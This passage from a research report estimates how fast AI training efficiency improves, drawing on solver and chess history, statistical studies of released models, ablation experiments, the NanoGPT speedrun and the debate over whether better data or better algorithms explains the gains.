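Both rows compare the same two methods. Sherry and Thompson also found larger gains on larger problems throughout their collection. The median algorithm family improved by 6% a year for problems of size 1,000, by 15% for a million and by 28% for a billion. Algorithms improved faster than hardware in 18% of families at size 1,000 and in 43% at a billion.

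A discovery can therefore be of little use when published but very useful later, once people take on larger problems (or, with some neural-network methods, larger training runs). Other discoveries never become useful. One well-known family of methods for multiplying matrices takes fewer steps in theory, but its fixed overhead is so large that Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation.

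### New chess programs on old computers

Chess allows an unusually direct measurement of an overhang, because modern programs can play on slow computers. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a leading chess program, could examine, to imitate older computers. The program played 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov on a desktop processor from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips. Hippke put the largest gap between old and new software at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

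*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) repeated the exercise with measured speeds of Stockfish on old PCs. This moved the date when Stockfish could have matched Kasparov on a PC to 1997. Programs of the time didn't reach that level on ordinary PCs until about 2006, so the gap was still around nine years. Good software can't make up for an extremely slow computer. Stockfish lost only 14 Elo points the first time Hippke halved its compute, but 335 points the twelfth and last time.

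Memory is another limit. Hippke's original test kept memory constant, but a hobbyist in the forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz* recalls that computers with a 486 processor had about 4 to 8 megabytes. Chess programs based on neural networks also did worse on slow processors, and some old machines may not be able to run them.

Hippke tried the reverse experiment too, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games to a current Stockfish on a modern computer, so Hippke couldn't tell how far behind it was. He could measure the gap between two more closely matched engines. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. That software gain of about 1.5× a year explains 50–70% of the improvement in playing strength over the period. The games were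 very fast, though, and the figure may differ in slower ones.

Chess had a large overhang in the sense that millions of home computers could have played like a world champion years before anyone had the software. It didn't produce a shock, because the software improved bit by bit. The top program's rating rose fairly steadily from 1985 to 2007, though several rating lists show a jump soon afterwards. Any field whose algorithms improve will appear to have had an overhang when people look back at its old hardware. The overhang measures how much people would have gained by jumping straight to later software, but not how likely that jump was.

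### What carries over to AI training

The table puts the main records on a common yearly scale.

| What improved | Period | Total software gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One production-planning problem (Bixby) | 1988–2003 | 43,500× | 2.0× |
| A set of linear programs (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 3,300× | 1.7× |
| Linear programs (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 9× | 1.1× |
| Mixed-integer programs, steps multiplied (Bixby) | 1991–2007 | 29,000× | 1.9× |
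| Mixed-integer programs, first against last (Lodi) | 1991–2007 | 68× | 1.3× |
| Mixed-integer programs (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 50× | 1.2× |
| Stockfish (Hippke) | 2013–2021 | 32× | 1.5× |

AI training seems to have improved faster than any of these. A comment on *Revisiting algorithmic progress* quotes an estimate that the compute needed for a given language-model performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is 2.8× a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals about 2.2 years of progress, compared with about 12 years at the 1.2× a year that Koch and colleagues found for mixed-integer programs. An advance that would be extraordinary for solver developers might therefore amount to only a very good year or two at an AI company.

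These numbers don't transfer to machine learning. A better solver usually gives the same answer sooner, whereas the scenario needs a more capable model. The most extreme gains in Sherry and Thompson's collection also came from replacing methods that wasted exponentially many steps. Nobody knows whether today's training methods are wasteful in the same way, because nobody knows how few operations it takes to train a model that can program. Byrnes's estimate from the human brain implies that they waste a lot, but a thousandfold reduction would still be small compared with a change from exponential to polynomial growth.

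The amount of effort also differs. When Grace wrote, individuals, pairs and university groups made most Go programs, so Christiano's point about neglected fields applies to part of the record she compiled.

One pattern probably carries over. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, Hanson suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore until computers get faster. Stockfish fits this explanation, since its developers test each change by playing thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on 1997 computers. So does the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told one of Grace's colleagues that the winning team had used an old method with a very efficient program for graphics chips. If Hanson is right, software gains partly follow hardware gains after a delay, and the chips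 AI companies have recently installed may already have made possible some large improvements that nobody has tried yet.

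## Estimates from published AI models

Most estimates of how fast AI training improves rely on models that companies and universities have already released, because hardly anyone will pay for a full-size training run with obsolete methods. For each model, a researcher needs to know how much compute went into training it, how well it performs and when it came out.

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt popular image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the neural network behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, took 44 times less compute after seven years. The average gain was 44^(1/7) ≈ 1.7× a year, or a halving about every 16 months. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses this as its historical rate. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to data on image classifiers and found that better methods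 halved the required compute every nine months, a gain of 2.5× a year. Researchers have since used both approaches on language models.

### Comparing models with the same score

To measure how fast the compute needed for a fixed score falls, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark score.
2. List the models that reach it, with their training compute and release dates.
3. Keep the first model, and each later one that used less compute than all its predecessors.
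4. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the yearly fall.

With only two models the line passes through both, so the calculation is easy to do by hand. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and learned from 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which comes to

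6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An allowance of 10% for post-training raises this to 8.6 × 10²⁴. About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which did at least as well on about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, 11 times less. To convert that to a yearly rate, raise it to the power 12/7.5:

11^(12/7.5) ≈ 46× a year

The newer model scored higher, so in that respect 46× is too low. But it reasons at length before answering and wrote about seven times as much text on the tests, so part of its improvement came from inference compute, which the calculation leaves out.

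The result is also very sensitive to errors. If the newer model really used twice as much training compute as estimated, the rate drops from 46× to 15× a year. Shorter intervals between models make this worse, because annualizing then raises the compute ratio to a higher power. In an absurd example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, had similar scores and used about a fifth of the training compute. At face value, that is a rate of 5¹², or about 240 million× a year.

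### Adding time to a scaling law

The statistical approach doesn't require models with equal scores. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts how good a model will be from its size and the amount of text it learns from:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error from having a finite model, and the third is the error from finite data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from real models.

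This formula describes one fixed set of training methods. To let the methods improve, Ho and colleagues made both errors shrink over time:

L = E + (A / N^α) · e^(−a·t) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b·t)

Here t is the number of years since some reference date, and a and b are the rates at which progress shrinks the two errors. Shrinking the model-size error by e^(−a·t) has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters by e^(a·t/α). A model trained t years later therefore performs like an older one that was larger by that factor. The factor reaches 2 when a·t/α = ln 2, and the same reasoning works for data, so

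doubling time for effective model size = (α / a) · ln 2

doubling time for effective data = (β / b) · ln 2

Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two gains multiply and their growth rates add up:

1 / (doubling time for effective compute) = 1 / (doubling time for size) + 1 / (doubling time for data)

Suppose better methods double effective model size every 24 months and effective data every 12 months. In 24 months, effective size grows 2× and effective data 4×, so effective compute grows 8×. This is three doublings, or one every eight months. Each doubling of effective compute halves the compute needed to reach a given loss.

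Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted the equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with test results on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They tried about 90 versions and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, which sets E to zero because the data are insufficient to estimate it precisely, the required compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7× reduction per year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×, and most people round the central figure to 3×. Pooling the ten best versions gives a similar central estimate of 7.8 months but widens the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, so much of the uncertainty is about which equation to use.

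*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to the Solow residual, the economic growth left over after accounting for capital and labor. Here, the residual includes any improvement that doesn't come from a larger model or dataset, including better-chosen training text.

*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the statistical approach has the advantage of in effect averaging over all levels of performance, so nobody has to choose one. But it needs a lot of data and assumes a particular scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

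The equation also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. On that assumption, the total gain from 2014 to 2023 was about 22,000×, but the data don't show a gain of even 10,000×. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, suggest that much of the discrepancy comes from methods that save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs.

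### Estimates from benchmark scores

Predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article is a long way from what a programmer does, so later studies used scores on harder tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. This is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but with different units: GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that a model's capability C rises with the logarithm of its training compute F:

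C = k · ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is how good the training methods are. AI companies have increased compute and improved their methods at the same time, so it is hard to tell from the overall trend how much each contributed. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k from families of Meta models. Within each family, the models differed in size but were trained with the same methods and data. The estimated slope averaged 0.168 across the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Using that slope, they calculated b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones.

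If b rises by 0.297 in a year, k · ln F can fall by the same amount without changing capability. This means ln F can fall by 0.297 / 0.168 ≈ 1.77, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

The calculation takes k from only 12 models, and k matters enormously because it sits in the denominator of an exponent. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4× a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×, and Ho and colleagues don't know why the families differ so much. They also tried other methods on the same benchmark scores:

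| Method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| k from all models, b from the most capable ones | 2.7× |
| k from all models, b from the best-trained ones | 3.5× |
| k from the three Llama families, b from the most capable ones (main method) | 6× |
| k from the three Llama families, b from the best-trained ones | 9× |
| Models with about the same capability (median) | 10× |
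| One regression on compute and release date together | 20× |

The two lowest figures are probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting one line through all of them counts some of the improvement from methods as an effect of compute. The regression at the bottom also separates compute from methods poorly, but its estimate came out high.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did a similar calculation with METR's time horizon, which is closer to programming than most benchmarks. Within two families of models, a 1% increase in training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45%. The best models' time horizon was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3× a year. Compute would have had to grow about 14× a year to produce that growth alone, since 3.3^(1/0.454) ≈ 14. Compute actually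 grew much more slowly, which leaves about 3.5× a year of software progress, with a 95% interval of roughly 2× to 37×.

This estimate includes some of the gains from post-training, which the 2024 figure deliberately leaves out. But it relies on only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. It also inherits the weakness Fithian found in the time horizon, which can grow quickly over a range where tasks hardly get harder for AI.

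*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses far more models. Its sample has 809, released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its equation has separate terms for compute, release period and developer, which separates progress shared across the field from one company's advantage. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the yearly rate is roughly 3.5×.

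Mertens and colleagues also show that catch-up and frontier progress can look different in the same data. The compute needed to score 15%, which a model had already done by January 2023, fell about 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. At the frontier, the best model's score rose from 30% to 85%, while the compute behind it grew about 5,000-fold. The extra compute was enough to explain the whole rise. Shared progress and company know-how also helped, but GPT-4.5, the top model at the end, used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models.

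### The dispute over catch-up

The highest well-known estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. At each of 12 score levels, he fitted a line to the models that used the least compute.

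The 12 lines gave rates from about 2× to 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×. The 60× in the title is a weighted average on a logarithmic scale. Scher chose the weight for each level and gave none to scores of 50 or above. His overall estimate for catch-up was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

A critic objected that most of the result came from two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe that Meta and xAI used vast amounts of compute to make up for inefficient training. If so, a later model could match theirs with much less compute without being especially efficient itself. The critic wanted separate figures for matching models like these and for matching GPT, Claude or Gemini.

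Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted average dropped considerably, from 57× to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×. Three score levels that included neither model gave rates between 16× and 26×. The critic conceded that the original claim was wrong, but still thought the method was unreliable because its answers vary so widely.

Scher and the critic disagreed less about what would happen next. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 66 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later a score of 65 would take as little as 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 20 times less. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³, about 13 times less. Both forecasts imply gains far above 3× a year, although the critic expected this measure to overstate true catch-up progress.

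Scher seems to be right that 3× is too low for catch-up. His method counts distillation as progress, which is reasonable for measuring catch-up but makes his figures a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Data | Period | Stage of training | Central estimate per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Word prediction, 231 models | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | 2.7× | 1.8×–6.3× (95%) |
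| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 38 benchmarks | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1×–50× across families |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | 2019–2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3.5× | 2×–37× (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, 809 models | 2022–2025 | Mostly pre-training, no reasoning models | 3.5× (converted from 7.5× in total) | None for the yearly rate |
| Scher, for MIRI | Average of ten benchmarks | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted) | 2×–200× (80%), around his own estimate of 20× |

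Pre-training is the initial learning from text. The interval in the top row may be too narrow, because Epoch AI lists an interval of 1.5× to 64× for the same study after a recalculation with updated data.

Companies often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Errors in those estimates matter most when a researcher picks the model that reached each score with the least compute, because models with underestimated compute are especially likely to be picked. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year until he found mistakes in the figures for a couple of models. Overestimates can also distort the trend line if they affect the first model to reach a score. Mertens and colleagues used rough outside estimates for many of the large closed models, but leaving those models out didn't change their main conclusions.

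AI developers also differ in skill, but the 2024 equation assumes that they all have equally good methods on any given date. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Even within one company, after adjusting for release date, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

These differences bias the estimate if they correlate with compute. If the companies with the best methods also train the largest models, some of the gains from their methods look like gains from compute, and the estimate of software progress is too low. If small teams make up for a lack of chips with better methods, extra compute looks less useful than it is, and the estimate is too high. Whitfill (2025) raised this problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Anson Ho, who led both the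 2024 and 2025 estimates, accepts that it could be devastating and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower than the 2024 paper found.

Mertens and colleagues included a term for each developer, which should remove part of the bias. Their result still depends on which developers they include. For the 122 models from major developers alone, the gain over the whole period is only about 2.2×, and the uncertainty is large enough that there could have been no gain.

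Developers may also train models to do well on particular benchmarks. A newer model would then seem to match an older one with much less compute while being worse at most other things. Ho and colleagues (2025) tested for this by comparing models' scores on benchmarks that AI companies had reported with their scores on benchmarks the companies hadn't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported ones, equivalent to less than three months of progress at the usual pace, and the difference could easily have been chance. But a lab can train for a benchmark without reporting its score, and both groups consist of benchmarks, so the comparison can't show whether models have improved as much at ordinary work.

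For recent models, the most serious gap in the data is post-training compute. Companies publish very little about it, so most datasets count only pre-training. A study that measures only word prediction misses the gains from post-training, so its rate is too low as a measure of overall progress. A study that uses benchmark scores includes many of those gains but not all the compute behind them, so its rate may be too high. Scher thought post-training added less than 10% to the compute of most models in his data, but some, such as Grok 4, used a lot of post-training compute. Anthropic has put progress in post-training at 3× a year, but calls the figure informal and gives no reasoning for it.

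### Best guesses in 2026

Anson Ho reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. Counting all training compute, including post-training, his best guess was about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He called the evidence shoddy and warned that his answer might change from one day to the next.

Ho's main argument for rapid progress is that different methods all give estimates of a severalfold gain each year. He also compares models trained with about the same amount of compute at different dates. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores far higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, an older version of the test that Mertens and colleagues used. From this he estimates a gain of 2× to 5× a year. People inside AI companies give similar numbers. In 2025 Dario Amodei guessed about 4× a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

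The agreement is weaker evidence than it might appear, because the studies rely on some of the same data. The 2025 estimate, the time-horizon estimate and Scher's all use Epoch AI's figures for training compute. The first two also use the Llama 3.1 family to work out how much compute helps. If Epoch's figures are wrong in the same direction, the estimates could agree and all be wrong.

The most recent estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), is lower, at about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli mainly wanted to know how fast AI becomes cheaper to run, so his estimate is compatible with Ho's guess. He combined four earlier estimates, preferring the one from *The Price of Progress*, a study of inference prices, and using three estimates of training efficiency as a check. He found that the rate of efficiency progress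 was the largest source of uncertainty in his model of AI research.

Other publications from 2026 still use the older studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year, which matches the 2024 paper's original interval. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) gives 3× to 60×. The lower figure in each range comes from language models released before 2024, and so before the first reasoning models.

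This uncertainty strongly affects whether a discovery would count as a sudden change for programming. A tenfold gain equals 3.3 years of progress at a normal rate of 2× a year, but only about seven months at 50×. Both rates are within Ho's 80% interval. However, the highest rates come mostly from catch-up, and the normal rate at the frontier is probably lower. If so, a tenfold gain there would be a bigger jump than Scher's figures imply.

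### What an average rate can't show

Even a perfectly accurate yearly average would give little information about the size of individual jumps. Suppose efficiency improves exactly 3× a year for five years, for a total of 243×. It could reach about the same total, and so the same average, by improving only 1.5× a year if one discovery in the third year multiplied it by another 32 overnight. Programmers who would have time to adjust to the steady improvement might not have time to adjust to the jump.

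The equation in the 2024 paper couldn't distinguish these histories, because it assumes that the errors shrink smoothly. A sudden improvement would appear partly as a slightly higher average rate and partly as scatter around the curve. Ho and colleagues (2024) say that the method can't give reliable results for short periods or individual innovations. They checked whether the rate had changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017 than before, but the other dates showed only small differences. They didn't consider this strong evidence of a speed-up, and they had too little data to rule out a weaker one.

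Mertens and colleagues estimated a separate level of efficiency for each of three periods, to allow for uneven progress. All of the 7.5× gain appears between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the second, which ended in June 2024. The estimate is essentially flat between the second and the third. Because each period lasts between nine months and a year, the gain could have built up gradually over many months rather than in a sudden jump. The margins of error are also wide enough that efficiency may have doubled again by the third period without showing up in the estimate.

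## Experiments that isolate single improvements

Experiments can show how much a particular method helps, which is hard to learn from statistics on released models. In the usual experiment, called an ablation, researchers train a model with current methods, swap one method for its predecessor, and train the model again. If the older version needs 1.5 times as much training compute to reach the same loss, the newer method has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5×. Everything else, including the data, stays the same, so differences in skill between companies can't distort the result. But the training runs are expensive, so public experiments mostly use very small models.

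Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' equation implies for 2012–2023. They used a model with 3.6 million parameters, about a thirtieth the size of the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They tried several learning rates for each version of the model, since a method can look bad merely because the settings suit its rival. Then they compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

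| Part of the training method | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Where the network rescales its internal signals | post-RMSNorm to pre-RMSNorm | 1.87× |
| Rule for adjusting the parameters (the optimizer) | SGD to AdamW | 1.7–1.9× |
| How the model keeps track of word order | sinusoidal to rotary encoding | 1.44× |
| Function applied inside each layer | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| How the learning rate changes during training | older schedules to newer ones | under 1.05× |

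The gains from different improvements also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four improvements at once, efficiency fell by 1.33×, while multiplying the separate results had predicted a loss of about 3.5×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. They also found that papers introducing a method usually report a larger gain than later papers that test it. A company that added a newly announced tenfold improvement to its existing methods might well gain less than tenfold.

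Together, the improvements they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10×. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test brought the total to less than 100×, which left most of the 22,000× gain unexplained.

### Gains that grow with scale

The missing gains seem to come largely from replacing LSTMs with transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary. A transformer, the design Google researchers published in 2017, compares all the tokens in a passage with one another in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, with up to 29 million parameters for the transformers. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient, and at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it was 26 times as efficient. (A later revision of the paper raises the first figure to 7.9×.)

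The gain grows because transformers make better use of extra compute. Ten times as much compute cut the avoidable part of the transformer's loss by about 19% and that of the LSTM's by about 14%. The difference compounds with every further tenfold increase in compute.

If the gain follows a power law, two measurements are enough to fix its exponent:

k = ln(26 / 6.3) / ln(30) ≈ 0.417

gain at compute C ≈ 6.3 × (C / 10¹⁵)^0.417

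Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the gain by about 2.6.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Transformer's gain over the LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.3× | measured |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ | 26× | measured |
| 10¹⁸ | about 110× | extrapolated |
| 10²⁰ | about 760× | extrapolated |
| 10²³ | about 14,000× | extrapolated |

The original paper estimates a total of the same order, a gain of 21,400× by 2025 at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, counting all the improvements Gundlach and colleagues considered. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed 846×, correcting the balance between model size and data contributed nearly 10×, and all the other improvements together contributed about 2.5×. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 91% of the total.

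Developers can spend a given amount of training compute on a bigger model or on more text, and the correction changed the balance between the two. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into the model, so that ten times the compute would mean 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase. Their rule is named after their model, Chinchilla. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, switching to it improved efficiency by only 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, but by 3.4× at 10²² and 7.3× at 10²³. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that nobody noticed the mistake earlier because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs.

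Scale dependence also means that measured progress can continue after invention has stopped. Suppose a company adopts transformers and then only increases the size of its training runs each year. Its models will become more efficient every year compared with an LSTM of the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues put this apparent progress at about 63% a year, but there is none when the comparison is with an ordinary transformer. Forethought notes that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the total gain by 2025 would have been 155× instead of 21,400×. Some of the yearly gains estimated from published models may therefore come from growing compute.

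### A very long extrapolation

The two measurements span a 30-fold range of compute, and reaching 10²³ FLOP requires extending the line by a further factor of more than three million. If the true exponent were 0.1 higher, the gain at 10²³ FLOP would be about 86,000× instead of 14,000×. If it were 0.1 lower, the gain would be about 2,200×.

The paper's own tests show the same sensitivity. The total gain for 2012–2023 is 3,360× in the later revision, down from 6,930× in the original. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction moves that total to between 485× and 35,860×, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. A less cautious way of varying the slopes gives a range of 17× to 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is much more reliable than any particular total.

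The LSTMs may also have been less well tuned than the transformers. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but few have tried to scale LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a standard LSTM setting, lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, and nobody knows how many similar improvements remain. Earlier research is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which transformers also had the steeper slope, and another study that found little difference between designs.

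The original transformer results offer a rough check at a larger scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) compared the compute used for the 2017 transformers with that used for rival translation systems of similar quality. They estimated a gain of 20× to 50×, while extrapolating Gundlach and colleagues' line to that scale gives about 91×, according to Forethought. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the rivals included designs other than LSTMs and the task was translation. Still, they suggest that the transformer's advantage kept growing beyond the sizes Gundlach and colleagues tested, though perhaps more slowly than their line implies.

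In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho accepts that scale dependence matters but doesn't want to rely on one paper. The slope could change at larger scales. Byrnes finds it odd that the original paper explained nearly all of the 22,000× gain, since it left out methods for handling long texts, which should have contributed something.

The paper may also undercount scale-dependent improvements. It assumes a constant 2× gain for mixture-of-experts, a design that splits a network into many parts and uses only a few for each token. Forethought cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute, but they disagree about its size. One estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP.

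### Small versions of GPT-2

Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own experiments on scaled-down versions of GPT-2, at two sizes, to separate improvements that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. In the first group they tested layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way of doing the transformer's comparisons. Together these gave a gain of up to 3.5×. The improvements in the second group made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect as the models got larger.

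That pattern makes it easy to miss a good idea. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs, looked unimpressive in 2019 because most tests used small models that had memory to spare. In a guest article for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, writes that it later became important in large models. He guesses that improvements like this one account for about 99% of the total historical gain, mostly because of the transformer and its derivatives.

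That figure makes the experiments look like stronger evidence than they are. The larger model had only about 165 million parameters, so the tests could show that some methods don't help at small scale, but not how much they help at large scale. Sanderson and colleagues relied on published results for that. FlashAttention also saves time rather than arithmetic operations, so some of the 3.5× gain may not be a saving in compute. All the experiments measured loss, not whether the model got better at any task.

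### The NanoGPT speedrun

Many small improvements can add up to a large speed-up, as the NanoGPT speedrun shows. In this public contest, contributors try to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold speed-up, or an average of 4.6% per record (31^(1/77) ≈ 1.046).

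METR (2026) sorted the records by how original they were. Shallow and moderate ideas account for a speed-up of about 21×, and deeper ideas multiply that by roughly 1.5 to reach the total of 31×. One contributor got a 30% speed-up mostly by switching to a new software library. The deeper ideas included an optimizer called Muon, which developers later used in large models such as Kimi K2.

Most of the first 20 records applied or adapted existing research, and Muon was the only original invention among them. Over the whole contest, imported ideas contributed 6.7×, adapted ones 3.0× and invented ones 1.6×. As with the CPLEX release of 1998, a backlog of unused ideas made rapid progress possible for a while. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* spreads the gain from the same records over the years since GPT-2, which gives only about 1.6× a year.

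METR later estimated the human effort behind the records. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* gives the result as roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% speed-up, most of it on ideas that failed. At that price a tenfold speed-up takes

(ln 10 / ln 1.01) × 16 ≈ 3,700 hours

or a little under two years of one person's work. METR considers the estimate very uncertain. Even so, a tenfold gain on a small model seems to be surprisingly cheap once people can test ideas in minutes.

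The contest's gains might not carry over to a large model. Some of the tricks work only at one size, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some probably won't scale. But Gundlach found similar total gains on a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times the size of the contest model, and none of the improvements seemed to depend strongly on scale.

By April 2026, four records credited an AI system alongside a person. METR classified all four as shallow or moderate, but they weren't much different from recent human records. One of the AI systems found that the program had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone noticing. METR couldn't tell how much guidance the systems had received, how often they had failed or how much compute they had used. METR also noted in *Expenditure horizon* (2026) that published examples of AI contributions tend to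 be the successful ones.

Newer results come from a version of the contest in which entrants change only the optimizer and some related settings, aiming for the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 training runs that AI agents made over two weeks in May. The best agent needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for people. By August, people had lowered their record to 2,600. Prime Intellect then tested many more models. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, started at 3,290 steps and reached 2,726, which is 82% of the way to the human record. AI had clearly become good at this kind of work, although the models may have learned some of the ideas from published code or papers.

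### Better data or better algorithms

All these experiments hold the training data fixed, but AI companies have changed their data enormously. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included a lot of artificial text about mathematics, code and other things that benchmarks test. Millidge also cites the revenue of two companies that supply training data, Scale AI and Surge AI, which was around $1 billion each in 2025.

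He admitted that he had no detailed evidence, and proposed an experiment combining old and new training methods with old and new data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports such an experiment, which combined training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. It used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model and compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data gave a gain of 12.0×, and newer recipes gave 3.7×.

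The newest recipe with the newest data beat the oldest pair by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the two gains would give about 44×. So these gains overlap as well, at least when expressed as compute.

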